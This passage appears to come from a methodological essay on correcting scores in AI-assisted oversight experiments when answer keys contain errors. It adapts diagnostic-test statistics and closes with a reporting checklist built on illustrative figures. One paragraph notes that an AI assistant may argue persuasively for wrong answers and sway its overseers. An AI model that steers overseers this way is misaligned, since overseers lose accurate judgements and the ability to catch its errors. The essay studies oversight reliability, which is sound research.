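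Tests for an infection all detect one condition, while an oversight experiment may mix law, medicine and grammar. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* warns that a latent class model assumes every test measures the same underlying disease state. Medical cases also differ in difficulty, as *Understanding the Influence of Patient Factors on Accuracy and Decision-Making* found when several dentists assessed the same patients, but questions from different subjects can differ in how accurate both the key and the overseer are. If so, the experimenter should correct the scores for each subject separately, as with easy and hard items, which requires a large enough re-marked sample in each subject.

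Error rates must also describe the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated how often an AI judge caught each type of failure in customer conversations, but the correction needed the judge's detection rate for individual turns. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration. Similarly, an error rate for whole solutions can't be used to correct a score that measures how often overseers find the faulty step.

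Unlike a laboratory culture, an AI assistant can argue for its answer. It may be most persuasive where experts also err, because a mistake that convinced the key's author may well convince the overseer. This threatens every method that assumes the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, and also the narrower bounds that assume the overseer repeats at most half of the key's errors. The assistant's argument can even affect re-marking if the experts read it.

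Recording the overseers' verdicts before and after they see the argument would help to find the errors they share with the key. Suppose protocol A's overseers match the key on 808 items, and both are wrong on 79 of them. The overseers changed their minds on 200 of the 808 after reading the assistant's argument, and those 200 include 60 of the shared errors. Re-marking a random 100 of the 200 would reveal about 30 shared errors, compared with about 10 in a random 100 of all the matches. The experimenter should still check a smaller sample of the other 608 and weight the results.

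Medical researchers can often add a test that works by a different mechanism. Umemneku Chikere treats tests that detect the same biological component as dependent, but treats magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography as independent because one relies on magnetism and the other on how tissue absorbs radiation. Tests with different mechanisms can still make the same mistake, since a tumour could be too small for either scanner to detect. In AI-assisted oversight, however, experts, overseers and AI models often learn from the same texts, which makes their agreement weaker evidence in both latent class models and majority votes. Running a program, checking a formal proof or waiting for a predicted event would provide more independent evidence.

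Where no such source exists, verifying some of the items can greatly improve a latent class model's estimates. The schistosomiasis simulations in *Latent Class Analysis* included five tests with overlapping errors, used on 250 patients of whom 8% were infected. The average error in a test's estimated sensitivity was as large as 40 percentage points with no verified patients, but at most about 10 when 20% were verified. Verification mattered much more than choosing the right dependence model, and different models sometimes gave the same wrong answer. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises similar work by Albert and Dodd, who found that verifying even a small share of cases made the assumed dependence between tests largely irrelevant. However, the schistosomiasis simulations assumed perfect verification, which experts can't provide if they rely on the same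 textbook as the answer key.

### Do the medical corrections transfer?

The algebra of the medical corrections applies here unchanged, as the corrections for AI judges showed. Chen and colleagues call the formula behind those corrections the "classical misclassification relationship", and it doesn't depend on the answers being about disease. The assumptions can also be easier to check than in medicine, because a sandwiching experiment deliberately uses questions that experts can settle, while medical researchers studying an infection may have no better test to check against.

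For example, if 20 of 200 re-marked items have wrong keys, an overseer with 75% accuracy and independent errors should repeat about five of the 20 errors. If she repeats 16, the 95% interval for the share she repeats is 58% to 92%, and the experimenter can reject independence. If she repeats five, the interval is 11% to 47%, so the test may have missed some copying. PPI++ avoids this difficulty by measuring the effect of shared errors directly.

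The argument against using the medical corrections here is that their assumptions are likely to fail on the questions where people most need oversight. On very hard questions, keys are less accurate, re-markers may be no better, and overseers have more reason to defer to an AI. If no expert can settle the answer, the only branch left in the medical chart may be a different study design, such as planting faults, though natural faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

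*Catching One in Five* gives an extreme example of the limits of correction. It concludes that when an AI judge reports no failures at all, nobody can bound the true failure rate without independent human data. An oversight experimenter would be in the same position if a set of software tests passed every program.

Medical corrections therefore seem reasonable for questions that experts can settle with enough time, provided the experts re-mark a sample. Applying the same error rates to harder questions is speculation, so an experimenter who has to score those questions should report bounds.

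### A reporting checklist

Medical studies often leave out the details needed to judge a comparison between tests. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* examined 100 studies and found that 59 didn't describe how they compared the tests' accuracy. Eighteen used more than one reference standard, and 12 of those didn't explain how they chose one for each patient. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* recommends that studies report the exact reference procedure and the number of patients excluded from it.

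An example of good practice comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct an AI's count of similar comments in scientific reviews. The researchers had measured the AI's error rates without using any comparisons between two human reviewers. They applied the rates to such comparisons anyway, but called this a "plausible but untested assumption". To calculate intervals, they resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. An oversight experimenter should likewise keep questions about the same text together when resampling.

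In a seven-point checklist, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when the checks look bad, instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result. The checklist below adapts these recommendations to oversight, with entries for the running example when all errors are independent.

| What to report | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Target and raw scores | True accuracy on two-answer questions. Unaided overseers scored 58%, A 70%, B 78% and a separate expert 82%, on 1,000 items each. A and B used the same items. The other two used separate sets from the same pool. |
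| 2. Overseers and assistant | One assistant version throughout, items in random order, no keyed answers shown. |
| 3. Answer key | Taken from a textbook. No items excluded. |
| 4. Re-marking | Two outside experts worked without seeing the key, the verdicts or the AI's arguments, and a third settled disputes. They found 20 wrong keys in a random 200 of A and B's items, so *e* is 10% (6.6% to 14.9%). They also re-marked all 200 items on which A and B differed. |
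| 5. Shared errors and *J* | Of the 20 wrong keys in the random sample, A's overseers repeated 5 and B's repeated 3. *J* is 0.80 for A (0.70 to 0.90) and 0.80 for B (0.68 to 0.92). |
| 6. Corrected accuracy | By PPI++, 75% for A (71% to 79%) and 85% for B (81% to 89%). |
| 7. Comparison and PGR | B was right on 150 of the 200 differing items and A on 50, a lead of 10 points (7.3 to 12.7). With the separate expert as ceiling, PGR is 0.50 for A (0.36 to 0.64) and 0.83 for B (0.70 to 0.97). |
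| 8. Untested assumptions | PGR assumes that *J* is also 0.80 for the unaided overseers and the expert. The re-markers may share a mistaken belief with the key's author. B's lead would disappear if they had wrongly favoured B on 50 more items than A. |

If protocol A's overseers had instead copied 79 of the key's 100 errors, they would have repeated about 16 of the 20 errors in the sample, and the fifth entry would show this. The corrected accuracy in the sixth entry would still be about 75%.
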